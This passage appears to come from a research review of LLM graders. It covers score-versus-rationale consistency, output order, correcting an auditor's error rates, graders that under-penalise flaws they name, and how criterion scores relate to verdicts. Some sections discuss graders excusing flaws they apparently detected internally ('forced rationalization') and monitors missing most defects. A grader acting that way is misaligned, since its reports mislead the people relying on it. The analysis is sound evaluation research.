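Score-first was more consistent than reason-first in seven of the eight settings. If order made no difference and the settings were independent, score-first would be more consistent in at least seven of eight about 3.5% of the time. But the settings share graders and subjects, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. The count also doesn't show how large the differences were.

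The prompts differed in wording as well as order. The reason-first prompt asked for an explanation of why the answer does or does not meet the criterion, while the score-first prompt asked for a "brief justification". A short rationale has less room to contradict its verdict, but is more likely to be too vague. Some of the advantage may therefore come from length rather than order.

True/false verdicts were more consistent with their rationales than 0–10 scores were, again in seven of eight settings. A rationale can support a False by naming one missing requirement, but to support a 4 over a 7 it has to convey how much is missing. The auditor was told to allow for this by accepting any score that reasonably summarized the rationale and tolerating small differences. The 0–10 prompt lists the score before the explanation, whereas the true/false prompt in this comparison puts the explanation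 first. If the graders followed the order in their prompts, the 0–10 scores had the advantage of coming first and still matched their rationales less well.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the true/false verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models. Score-first was the most accurate of the three formats in five of eight settings. It gave credit more readily than reason-first, so it denied deserved credit less often but gave undeserved credit more often. GPT-OSS-120B, the auditor, was also one of the three voters. If its own judgment of an answer affected its audit, it would tend to pass accurate verdicts and flag inaccurate ones, and the consistency measure would partly measure accuracy.

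Zhang and colleagues also had each grader mark the same answers five times, and verdicts without a rationale were the most repeatable. When they changed the instructions to require stricter or looser evidence, score-first verdicts changed least in seven of eight settings. They count this second result as robustness, but a grader that follows its instructions poorly would also give verdicts that change little.

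The 0–10 scores were more stable than true/false verdicts on both measures in seven of eight settings. This is partly because of how agreement is calculated. A change from 7 to 8 lowers it by a tenth of a point, while a change from True to False lowers it by a full point.

In another comparison, the grader marked all the criteria in a single call. This lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and caused large drops in consistency for Qwen2.5-3B, which became more likely to answer True, especially for criteria early or midway through the list. For GPT-OSS-20B, the changes in consistency were mixed.

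### Why a better match is not evidence of faithfulness

A grader could toss a coin for its verdict and then write the best argument it can for whichever side came up. An auditor would find its rationales highly consistent with its verdicts, even though none of the reasons influenced them. A rationale written after the score could still accurately describe what caused the score, but consistency between the two can't establish that.

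The higher consistency that Zhang and colleagues found could arise because graders that score first fit their explanations to the score, as Pelrine and colleagues suspected. It could also arise because a grader reaches sound verdicts immediately and explains them well, and the audit provides no way to distinguish between these possibilities.

When a grader writes its reasons before its score, a mismatch can have a more legitimate cause. The score may reflect something in the work that the analysis missed, in which case the mismatch means the written reasons are incomplete. Score-first output may hide the same gap, since the grader can write reasons for the score it has already given.

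The order can change the score even when the reasons stay much the same. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, ten times each, from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems. These were their average ratings in one of the two prompt formats:

| Grader | Score only | Score-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
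| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

With the June version, asking for reasons after the score barely changed the average rating, but asking for them before the score raised it by 2 points. With the November version, asking for reasons raised the ratings by about a point in either order.

Chen and colleagues describe the June version's reasons as similar in the two orders. If so, similar lists of faults accompanied ratings of about 3 and about 5, and an auditor might well have accepted both, because the scale doesn't specify how many faults make a 5. Their prompt also told the model to weigh the number of issues more heavily than their impact. A list written first gives the model something to count, which may be why most scores fell and the gap between the orders shrank when they removed the special rules. They did not compare the ratings with human ones, so the experiment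 can't show which order was more accurate.

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have deliberated before writing its verdict even when the verdict came before the rationale. Zhang and colleagues state that they disabled thinking in separate experiments on using graders to improve finished answers, but not in the comparison of orders. If the model did deliberate, its verdicts followed some reasoning in all three formats, and only the position of the visible rationale changed. Qwen2.5-3B is not a reasoning model, so its results are easier to interpret.

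Some developers now have the grader give its score before its rationale. The grader in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which marks answers about mobile network security, gives four sub-scores and then a short rationale, with no reasoning shown in the final output. The stated purpose is to stop the rationale from influencing the scores. Leaving reasoning out of the output achieves this only if the model did no reasoning before giving the scores.

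### Does a poor rationale mislead a weak grader?

Zhang and colleagues also used the graders to train the answering models. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and the training method, GRPO, made the higher-scoring answers more likely relative to the rest. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained models on four test sets, two for each subject.

Score-first grading produced the best result in 12 of the 16 comparisons, counting two ties for first place. With the weaker grader, Qwen2.5-3B, it came first or tied in all eight. With GPT-OSS-20B it did so in only four of eight. Averaging the four test sets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, gives:

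| Model in training | Grader | Reason-first | Score only | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.420 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader writes inaccurate rationales, which then lead it to the wrong verdict. Their own results allow a test of this. If the rationale causes the errors, removing it should help as much as moving it to the end, because in both cases the grader gives its verdict without first writing any reasons.

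Removing the rationale helped less than moving it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing it gained about 60% as much as moving it, and for Qwen3-1.7B, removing it gained nothing on average. Across the eight comparisons with the weaker grader, verdicts without a rationale beat reason-first verdicts in four, lost in three and tied in one. A misleading rationale may therefore explain some of the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it can't explain all of the effect across the two models.

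The pattern of tied scores adds a little support for the suggestion. GRPO gets no training signal from answers with identical scores, and with the weaker grader, reason-first output produced the fewest ties in all four combinations of model and subject. In medicine, for example, 36.3% of answer pairs tied for Qwen2.5-1.5B with reason-first grading and 43.7% with score-first. Reason-first grading separated more answers but still trained worse models, so some of its distinctions were probably wrong.

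Something else must explain why score-first did better than no rationale at all. The request for a justification may itself have changed the verdicts, as with ChatGPT in Chiang and Lee's experiment. The advantage may also be due to chance, since many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

Azurmendi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Latxa as a grader, training a separate version for each of seven output formats. The scores improved when the model wrote its feedback and examples of errors after the score. Text written after the score can't affect it, so the benefit must have come from learning to produce that text.

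The advantage is also less certain for larger models. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a grader of the same size, score-first beat reason-first on three of four test sets, by 0.001 to 0.009. It lost on the fourth by 0.035, so its average was lower.

A grader with more consistent rationales does not necessarily train a better model. The 0–10 scores were less consistent with their rationales than the true/false verdicts were, but training on them produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Finer scores separate more answers, which gives GRPO more to learn from even if the rationales don't justify the exact numbers.

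### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues report no human check of their auditor, so nobody knows how many of its flags are mistakes. Such a check would let readers estimate the true mismatch rate from the flag rate.

Suppose that an auditor flags 8% of gradings. Compared with human labels on a sample, it catches 80% of true mismatches and raises a false alarm on 5% of gradings whose rationale does support the score. If m is the true mismatch rate, then

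0.08 = 0.80m + 0.05(1 − m)

and solving for m gives

m = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

The true rate is 4%, half of what the auditor reported. In 1,000 gradings, the auditor would catch 32 of the 40 mismatches but also flag 48 of the 960 sound gradings, so 60% of its flags would be false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM graders.

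When mismatches are rare, the estimated mismatch rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same 8% flag rate implies a true mismatch rate of 6.5% if the false-alarm rate is 3%, but only 1.4% if it is 7%. If the false-alarm rate is higher than the flag rate, the estimate turns negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. If 10 of 200 sound gradings are falsely flagged, the estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, with a margin of about 3 points either way, so the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 8%.

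When an auditor catches few mismatches, a flag rate near zero is weak evidence that mismatches are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that monitored transaction agents, caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and flagged nothing on one dataset. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate is barely above the false-alarm rate, because the denominator is then close to zero.

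The auditor's errors matter less for comparing output orders if its error rates are the same for both. If the auditor above flags 8% of score-first gradings and 14% of reason-first ones, the corrected rates are 4% and 12%, so score-first is still better, and by a wider margin. But reason-first rationales might be longer and easier to misread. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on them were 11% and its catch rate still 80%, their corrected rate would be 4.3%, and the difference between the orders would almost disappear.

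An audit of output order can collect human labels for reason-first and score-first gradings separately, which avoids assuming that error rates measured on one group also apply to the other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on an assumption of this kind. It used an LLM to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The LLM caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, but that sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments. The study applied the rates to such pairs on an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

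## How can a grader name a serious flaw and still give a high score?

A grader can identify a flaw correctly and still misjudge how many points to deduct for it, because these are separate tasks. In the clearest published cases, the grader describes a student's error accurately but deducts far fewer points than an expert does.

The invented proof from the first section leaves out one of its three cases and deserves 6 points out of 10. A grader might miss the flaw, call the proof complete and give it a 10. It might notice that remainder 2 is missing but excuse the flaw, saying the student obviously knows how to handle that case, and still give a 10. Or it might underweight the flaw, as the grader in that example did when it named the missing case but gave a 9. More careful checking helps a grader that misses flaws, but not one that finds a flaw and deducts too few points for it.

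### Marking real exam answers

*RealMath-Eval* tests graders on 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems, on topics such as trigonometric functions and sequences. Experts marked every answer against a step-by-step rubric. Four models then marked the same answers, with the problem, reference solution and rubric in the prompt. A second human marker re-marked 50 of the answers using the same rubric.

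| Marker | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 points or more | Off by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Second human (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | 0% |

The human result suggests that the rubric leaves trained markers little room to disagree. The two humans had no 2-point disagreements in 50 answers. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, but that would still be far below the rate for any of the models. The humans may also have shared conventions that the rubric doesn't state, which would put the models at a disadvantage.

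The paper calls its prompting "Reason-then-Score", but in the prompt printed in its appendix, the overall score comes first, followed by a short explanation. Another version of the prompt required a written, step-by-step check of the student's work before the score. With that version, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's scores that were off by 2 points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%, so the order of the output is unlikely to be the main problem.

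The rubric is cumulative. If a line of the reference solution is labeled "3 points", a student earns those points only if everything up to that line is correct. The prompt includes this rule and instructions to award the highest cumulative score the student reached, give partial credit, and weigh mathematical understanding more heavily than formatting.

### Two errors that the grader named

One problem asks students to simplify a trigonometric function f(x), find f(0), the period and the intervals where f increases, and prove an inequality for x between −π/4 and π/4. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14, with none for the second part, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 11.

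Gemini's rationale correctly identifies the substitution and calls it a "Major Error". It then gives full credit for f(0) and the period, and partial credit for the later steps under "Error Carried Forward", a convention that lets students earn points for work that follows correctly from an earlier wrong result. The rationale also mentions that the student's function happens to have the same minimum on the interval, −1/2, as the correct one.

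The function f(x) = √3 cos(2x − π/3) − 2 sin x cos x fits this description. It simplifies to sin(2x + π/3), but the student's substitution would turn it into sin(π/3 − 2x), which is its mirror image about x = 0. This reflection doesn't change the function's value at 0, its period or its minimum on an interval symmetric about 0, so a grader that compares those results with the reference solution finds them all correct. But the reflection does change the intervals on which the function increases, and the student's proof of the inequality is about the wrong function.

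The rationale could support a score of 11 if the marker gave credit for later work that follows correctly from an earlier error. It doesn't support that score under the cumulative rubric, where later lines earn points only if the earlier ones are correct.

The other answer concerns a sequence with a₁ = t and aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1, where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms. Students have to find the t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before, and then find the sum Tₙ of a second sequence, cₙ = 4ⁿ⁻¹ + n.

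The student wrote the first three terms as t, 3t + 1 and 12t + 4, required them to form a geometric sequence, and found t = 1. The value is right, but three terms don't prove that the pattern continues, and the student omitted the short proof that it does. Subtracting aₙ = 3Sₙ₋₁ + 1 from aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1 gives aₙ₊₁ = 4aₙ for every n from 2 onwards, and t = 1 gives a₂ = 4a₁ as well. In the second part, the student left out the first power of 4 when adding the terms. The final formula gives T₁ = 0, although the first term is 2.

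Gemini named both faults. It deducted 1 of 7 points for the lack of a general proof and 3 of 7 for the faulty sum. Its total score was 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

These deductions add up, and nothing in the rationale contradicts the total. An auditor who saw only the rationale and the score, without the rubric, would probably call them consistent. The error is in the price of each flaw, and finding it requires the rubric or an expert's marks. (Some graders' criterion scores do not even explain their totals, which is a separate problem.)

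The appendix describes two more answers that Gemini scored too high. In a triangle problem, a student wrote "By the Law of Cosines" and stated that all three sides equal 3, without showing the algebra. Gemini noticed the omission but took the phrase to imply that the student had done the work, and gave 14 out of 14 where the expert gave 9. In a sequence problem, another student left the derivation unfinished and never verified that the sequence was geometric. Gemini called this a "valid alternative method" and gave 7 points where the expert gave 1. Its rationale mentions that the second part of the answer is blank but shows no sign that Gemini detected the gap in the first part.

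### How common is this?

Nobody knows how often a grader names the flaw and over-scores anyway. *RealMath-Eval* analyses 64 answers on which Gemini's score was at least 2 points off, but it does not count how many of the rationales named the flaw. An LLM first sorted the 64 by cause, and human reviewers then corrected its labels:

| Cause of the disagreement | Answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
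| Error severity | 26 | How heavily to penalise a calculation or copying mistake |
| Logical rigour | 20 | Gaps in the argument, such as an unproved condition or a missing case |
| Process norms | 18 | Skipped steps, undefined variables or non-standard presentation |

These categories can't be used to count how many flaws were missed, excused or underweighted. The paper defines logical rigour as cases where the model overlooks a gap, but that category includes the first sequence answer, where Gemini named the gap in its rationale. A dispute over error severity could likewise involve a grader that carried an error forward or one that missed it.

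The sorting prompt also describes most of the possible causes as a strict human disagreeing with a lenient model. It has no clear category for a grader that penalised a calculation slip too heavily. The paper reports the size of the disagreements but not how many scores were too high or too low, so the overall direction of Gemini's errors is uncertain.

The four published answers are not typical of the 64 either. Gemini's scores for them were too high by 9, 6, 5 and 5 points, and only about five of its scores in the whole benchmark were off by 5 or more. These four cases show that a grader can name an error and deduct far too few points for it, but the smaller disagreements may have a different mix of causes.

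### Flaws that graders miss or excuse

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders rely on the final answer. Its VAIR dataset (valid answer, invalid reasoning) has 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems, each with a correct final answer and a deliberate flaw in the reasoning. To create the flaws, Sun and colleagues removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps of the solution, deleted an essential step, or had a model replace the argument with a circular one.

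Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means the reasoning has no flaws. The prompt included graded examples, such as a solution with its steps out of order, which earns a 1, and a solution that invents missing facts, which earns a 0.

Even so, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%. When both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong, no model gave full marks more than 2.6% of the time. In a separate test on grade-school problems, 195 people recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, slightly below the 80.8% rate at which they solved such problems themselves.

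The models rarely gave a 2, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave one to about a fifth of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that models which notice a flaw generally penalise it heavily. If so, most of the failures on VAIR come from missing or excusing the flaw, whereas Gemini's worst errors on the exam answers included giving too little weight to flaws. This difference is partly due to the scales, because a grader can deduct too little by many different amounts on a 14-point rubric, but on VAIR's scale a 2 is the only mark between a serious flaw and a perfect solution.

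Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' chains of thought to separate missed flaws from excused ones. "Blind endorsement" means the grader missed the flaw, and "forced rationalization" means it noticed something odd but made up a reason to accept it.

DeepSeek R1 gave an example of the second kind. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then states the answer, 25, without subtracting 15. R1 wrote that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but that the student must have used the number "internally". It called the omission minor and gave full marks.

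Human annotators also labelled 100 chains of thought to check the classifier. They found that the grader had rejected the flawed reasoning in 65, missed the flaw in 23 and excused it in 12, so about a third of the failures in this small sample were excuses. Claude agreed with the human label in 75 of the 100, so its counts for individual models are rough.

The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues present one of GPT-5.4's gradings as blind endorsement, but its chain of thought describes the student's steps as in a "somewhat scrambled order" before concluding there is no real flaw. By their definitions, this looks more like an excuse. For closed models, they could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a doubt that the model raised and then dropped.

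A chain of thought can also fail to mention a flaw that the model detected. Sun and colleagues looked for such cases in open-weight models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the reasoning in a solution was valid. The table compares how often the models' verdicts and the probe were correct, in percent:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdict | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
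|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Fact missing from the question | 68.2 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Step missing from the solution | 41.1 | 56.9 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

For missing facts, the probe did about as well as the verdicts, which suggests that the models had failed to detect the flaw. For shuffled steps, the probe did far better than the verdicts. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represented the flaw internally but passed the solution anyway, as they would if they were excusing the flaw.

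That conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to recognise shuffled text from information that the model never uses in grading. The result is also hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where a probe trained on all the groups of solutions performed near chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed. That group includes about 77% of the shuffled solutions.

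### When the rubric does not fix the cost

In legal grading, it can be harder to say whether the grader made a mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. None passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. LLM graders' assessments often differed from those of the official examining committee.

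Karp and colleagues list invented content, incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak argument among the models' limitations. A grader might miss a wrong citation because it doesn't know the provision, or it might notice the error and deduct too few points. Either could explain a difference between its score and the committee's.

Legal experts, too, can disagree about how much a flaw should lower a score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Every marker received the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

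The regulation combines two judgments, whether the candidate's conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. For a correct conclusion, the possible scores are:

| Quality of the reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Some | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The regulation doesn't specify which level applies when a candidate reaches the right conclusion but omits the legal provision that decides the case. Three answers to a question about a company director's authority did this. They relied on Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a general rule about when a company is bound, and never named Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the question.

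One examiner scored such answers at 1 or 2, and the other two scored them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three answers an average score in or near the higher range. Three averaged between the two ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33.

Suppose a grader writes that the answer omits the decisive provision, a serious flaw, and still gives it a 6, which is fairly high. The mathematics cases show the same pattern, but here two of the three examiners gave similar scores, and the regulation doesn't show that they were wrong. A reader who calls the 6 unsupported is siding with the strict examiner on a question the rubric leaves open.

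The examiners' agreement broke down only on this question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 both for the examiners and for a panel of three leading models. On the five answers to this question, it was −0.34 for the examiners. So the examiners were not careless or badly matched in general, but one question with five answers is weak evidence about rubrics as a whole.

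The models' agreement with the two more generous examiners does not make the higher scores correct. Developers commonly choose a grader by how well it matches the average of a human panel. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this would eliminate a grader that shared the strict examiner's reading, even though that reading is as compatible with the regulation as the majority's.

The mathematics rubric appears to leave less room for interpretation, since the second human marker gave most answers exactly the same score as the expert did. It is therefore more reasonable to blame the grader than the rubric for the score of 11 on the trigonometry answer.

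### Which explanations have researchers tested?

General leniency is the simplest explanation, but it can account for only a small part of Gemini's largest errors. The mean squared error of its scores on the exam answers was 2.96, and

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

so even if the variance were zero, Gemini's average over-score could be no more than √2.96, or about 1.7 points. A grader that was uniformly generous by that amount would not give 11 points to an answer worth 2. VAIR also counts against uniform leniency. The models almost never gave full marks to solutions with wrong answers, and they marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound ones.

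The habit of giving partial credit fits the trigonometry answer well, since Gemini's rationale names the convention it applied. The prompt asked for partial credit, so the habit may come partly from the instructions. One alternative prompt in *RealMath-Eval* told the grader to continue unclear work in the student's own direction before scoring it, though not to give full credit for the continuation. The share of scores that were off by 2 points or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%, as one would expect if charitable reading were part of the problem. But this prompt and the one that required a written check both kept the request for partial credit. There is no direct test, which would remove that request and mark the same answers again.

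Showing the grader how many points experts deduct for flaws made little difference. When the prompt included one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer to the same problem, each with its marks, 26.0% of Gemini's scores and 27.5% of Qwen's were still off by 2 points or more. Two examples may not include the flaw in the answer being graded, so a list of fixed deductions might work better.

Grading accuracy also varied with who wrote the answer. The same models marked 224 solutions that other language models had written to the same problems. Only 12.8% of Gemini's scores were off by 2 points or more, less than half its rate on the students' answers. The paper suggests that students make more varied and less predictable errors than language models do. Untidy presentation is not the main cause, because the scores for 64 of 72 misgraded student answers were still at least 2 points off after a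 model rewrote the answers in textbook style. Students' answers may simply contain more half-finished arguments, which give a grader more chances to award undeserved partial credit.

Sun and colleagues tested the influence of a correct final answer most directly. They took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had passed and made the final answer wrong by adding 1, without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected between 50.5% (Qwen3-4B) and 87.3% (Qwen3-235B) of them. The effect was similar when the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations at the answer with those produced by the wrong answer.

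The correct answer was therefore one cause of the passing verdicts. This doesn't show that it made the models overlook or excuse the bad reasoning, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves to fail anyway. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular argument. After the change, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted reasoning still doesn't mention the circularity. Sun and colleagues count this as a "strict rejection", which they define as identifying and penalising a flaw in the reasoning. It would be more informative to measure how often the models named the original flaw before and after the change.

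All four published exam answers also contained a correct result, such as the right value of t or the right area. The graders were given the reference solution, so they could have matched results without checking the steps. *RealMath-Eval* did not alter the students' final answers to test this.

Vague scale points can't explain all the failures. In the tests on open-weight models, the models could only mark a solution correct or incorrect, and they were instructed to mark it incorrect if it had logical gaps or invalid steps, even if the final answer was right. They still marked many such solutions correct. The standard may be debatable for solutions with deleted steps, however, because people given the same rubric and examples as the frontier models did little better than chance on them.

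The Thai results are the best evidence that an unclear rubric can produce scores that look too high for the stated flaw, but the questions they compare also differ in the law they cover and in difficulty. None of these studies had graders mark the same answers with a rubric that stated how many points to deduct for the flaw and again with one that didn't.

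## Does the overall verdict follow from the grader's own criterion scores?

The overall verdict often follows only loosely from the criterion scores. In a 2025 test of four graders, each grader's scores on five criteria accounted for 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts at best and only about 10% at worst. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because a grader can weigh the criteria differently from question to question, while the test fits one set of weights to all questions.

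When a grader points out a flaw only in prose, readers have to guess how much the flaw should lower the score. When it also scores each criterion, part of its reasoning is already numerical, and researchers can use a regression to compare those scores with the overall verdict.

### Fitting one set of weights

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use the term "schematic adherence" for how well a grader's criterion scores predict its overall verdict. Their basic model is

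oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict in grading i, and fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the five criterion scores from the same grading. The regression chooses the constant β₀ and the weights β₁ to β₅ that bring the predictions as close as possible to the verdicts. The weights are the same for every grading, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict that they miss. The share of variance explained is

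R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. The top of the fraction adds up the squared errors of the predictions, and the bottom adds up the squared errors from guessing the average every time. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly. An R² of 0 means that they do no better than the average.

Psychologists have long used a similar method, called policy capturing, on human judges. They estimate the weight a person gives each criterion from many judgments, then compare these weights with the ones the person reports. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people have partial insight into their own weights.

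Feuer and colleagues ran their test on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The grader compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, such as GPT-4, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it writes a brief justification and picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The prompt then instructs the grader to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain" and to give an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt forbids any other criteria.

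### How much the criteria explained

| Grader | R², one weight per criterion | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87–91% |

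The second R² column comes from a more flexible model that adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair. It can capture a rule such as "style matters more when the answer is correct". It raises R² by only 2 to 4 points, so simple rules of that kind, applied to every question, explain little of what the basic model misses.

Some of the unexplained variance arises because the researchers recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a score from a reply. For DeepSeek-R1-32B this happened in 13% to 21% of cases without reasoning, and in 8% or 40% with reasoning, depending on the set of answers. If a grader's verdicts follow perfectly from its criterion scores and average out near a tie, turning a random fifth of the criterion scores into ties lowers R² from 1 to about 0.8. Extraction failures could therefore account for much of the 71% unexplained variance if that figure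 reflects the set with 40% failures, but not for much of the 87–91%. They can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 26%, since its failure rate was 0.06%.

Human reviews provide a rough yardstick for the better graders, and they can also produce an R² well below 1. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated system for writing research papers, reports 282 human reviews of the system's papers. Reviewers' ratings of a paper's contribution had a correlation of 0.743 with their overall ratings, so contribution alone explained about 55% of the variance (0.743²). All five criteria together explained the same share for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison isn't exact, because the reviews pool many people who may weigh criteria differently, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had explicit instructions to consider only the five criteria.

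Feuer and colleagues also applied the test to the benchmark's final rankings, which combine each model's results over all the questions, and R² rose to 0.998. Because every model answers the same questions, differences in weighting between questions tend to cancel out in the totals, as do random errors. The fit for the rankings can therefore be nearly perfect even when individual verdicts don't follow from their criterion scores.

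### When the criteria measure nearly the same thing

Most criteria correlated with one another at above 0.93, averaged over the four graders. Two criteria with a correlation of 0.93 share about 86% of their variance, so a separate score for completeness adds little once the grader has scored correctness. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse".

One cause of the overlap between criterion scores could be a halo effect, in which the grader's general impression of an answer affects its score on every criterion. But good answers also tend to be good in several ways at once, and the answers in this comparison came from models as far apart as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do worse than GPT-4 on almost any task. The prompt may add to the overlap because it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

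Separating halo from real quality requires an estimate of how good each piece of work is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated the quality of 2,377 student essays and the severity of 12 graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, then measured how strongly the remaining errors on different criteria were correlated. Sub-scores from a single call showed a halo effect, but there was no credible evidence that it was stronger than in trained human raters. In an exploratory test, scoring each criterion in its own call roughly halved the effect. Feuer and colleagues found that judging the criteria in isolation changed the models' absolute scores dramatically but left their rankings largely stable.

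The halo effect also makes a high R² harder to interpret. As with written rationales, a close match doesn't show that the criterion scores produced the verdict. GPT-4o-mini's 74% could reflect careful weighing of the criteria, a general impression that influenced both the scores and the verdict, or a mix of the two.

### When the weights change with the question

The prompt invites the grader to weigh the criteria differently for each task, and a sensible grader would. For example, correctness should count for more in an answer about a drug dose than in a birthday poem. A regression that pools all the questions fits only one weight per criterion, so differences in weighting between tasks show up as unexplained variance.

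An invented grader has two criteria, correctness and style. A score of 5 means the first answer is much better, and a 1 means the second is. The grader compares two pairs of answers to a question about a drug, considering only correctness, and two pairs of answers to a request for a poem, considering only style.

| Question | Correctness | Style | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 5 | 1 | 5 |
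| Drug dose | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Birthday poem | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Birthday poem | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Every verdict follows exactly from the criterion scores and the weights for its question. But in the pooled data, the scores (5, 1) appear once with a verdict of 5 and once with a verdict of 1, so the best prediction from them is 3. The same is true of (1, 5). The average verdict is also 3, so the residual and total sums of squares are both 16 and R² is 0. Adding squares and products of the scores to the regression doesn't help, because no function of the two scores can give different predictions for identical scores. A separate regression for each question would give an R² of 1.

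A low pooled R² therefore doesn't prove that a grader ignored its own criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses the measure again on the same four graders and claims that no weighting of the criteria can account for verdicts with low adherence. The example contradicts that claim if the weights are allowed to differ between questions.

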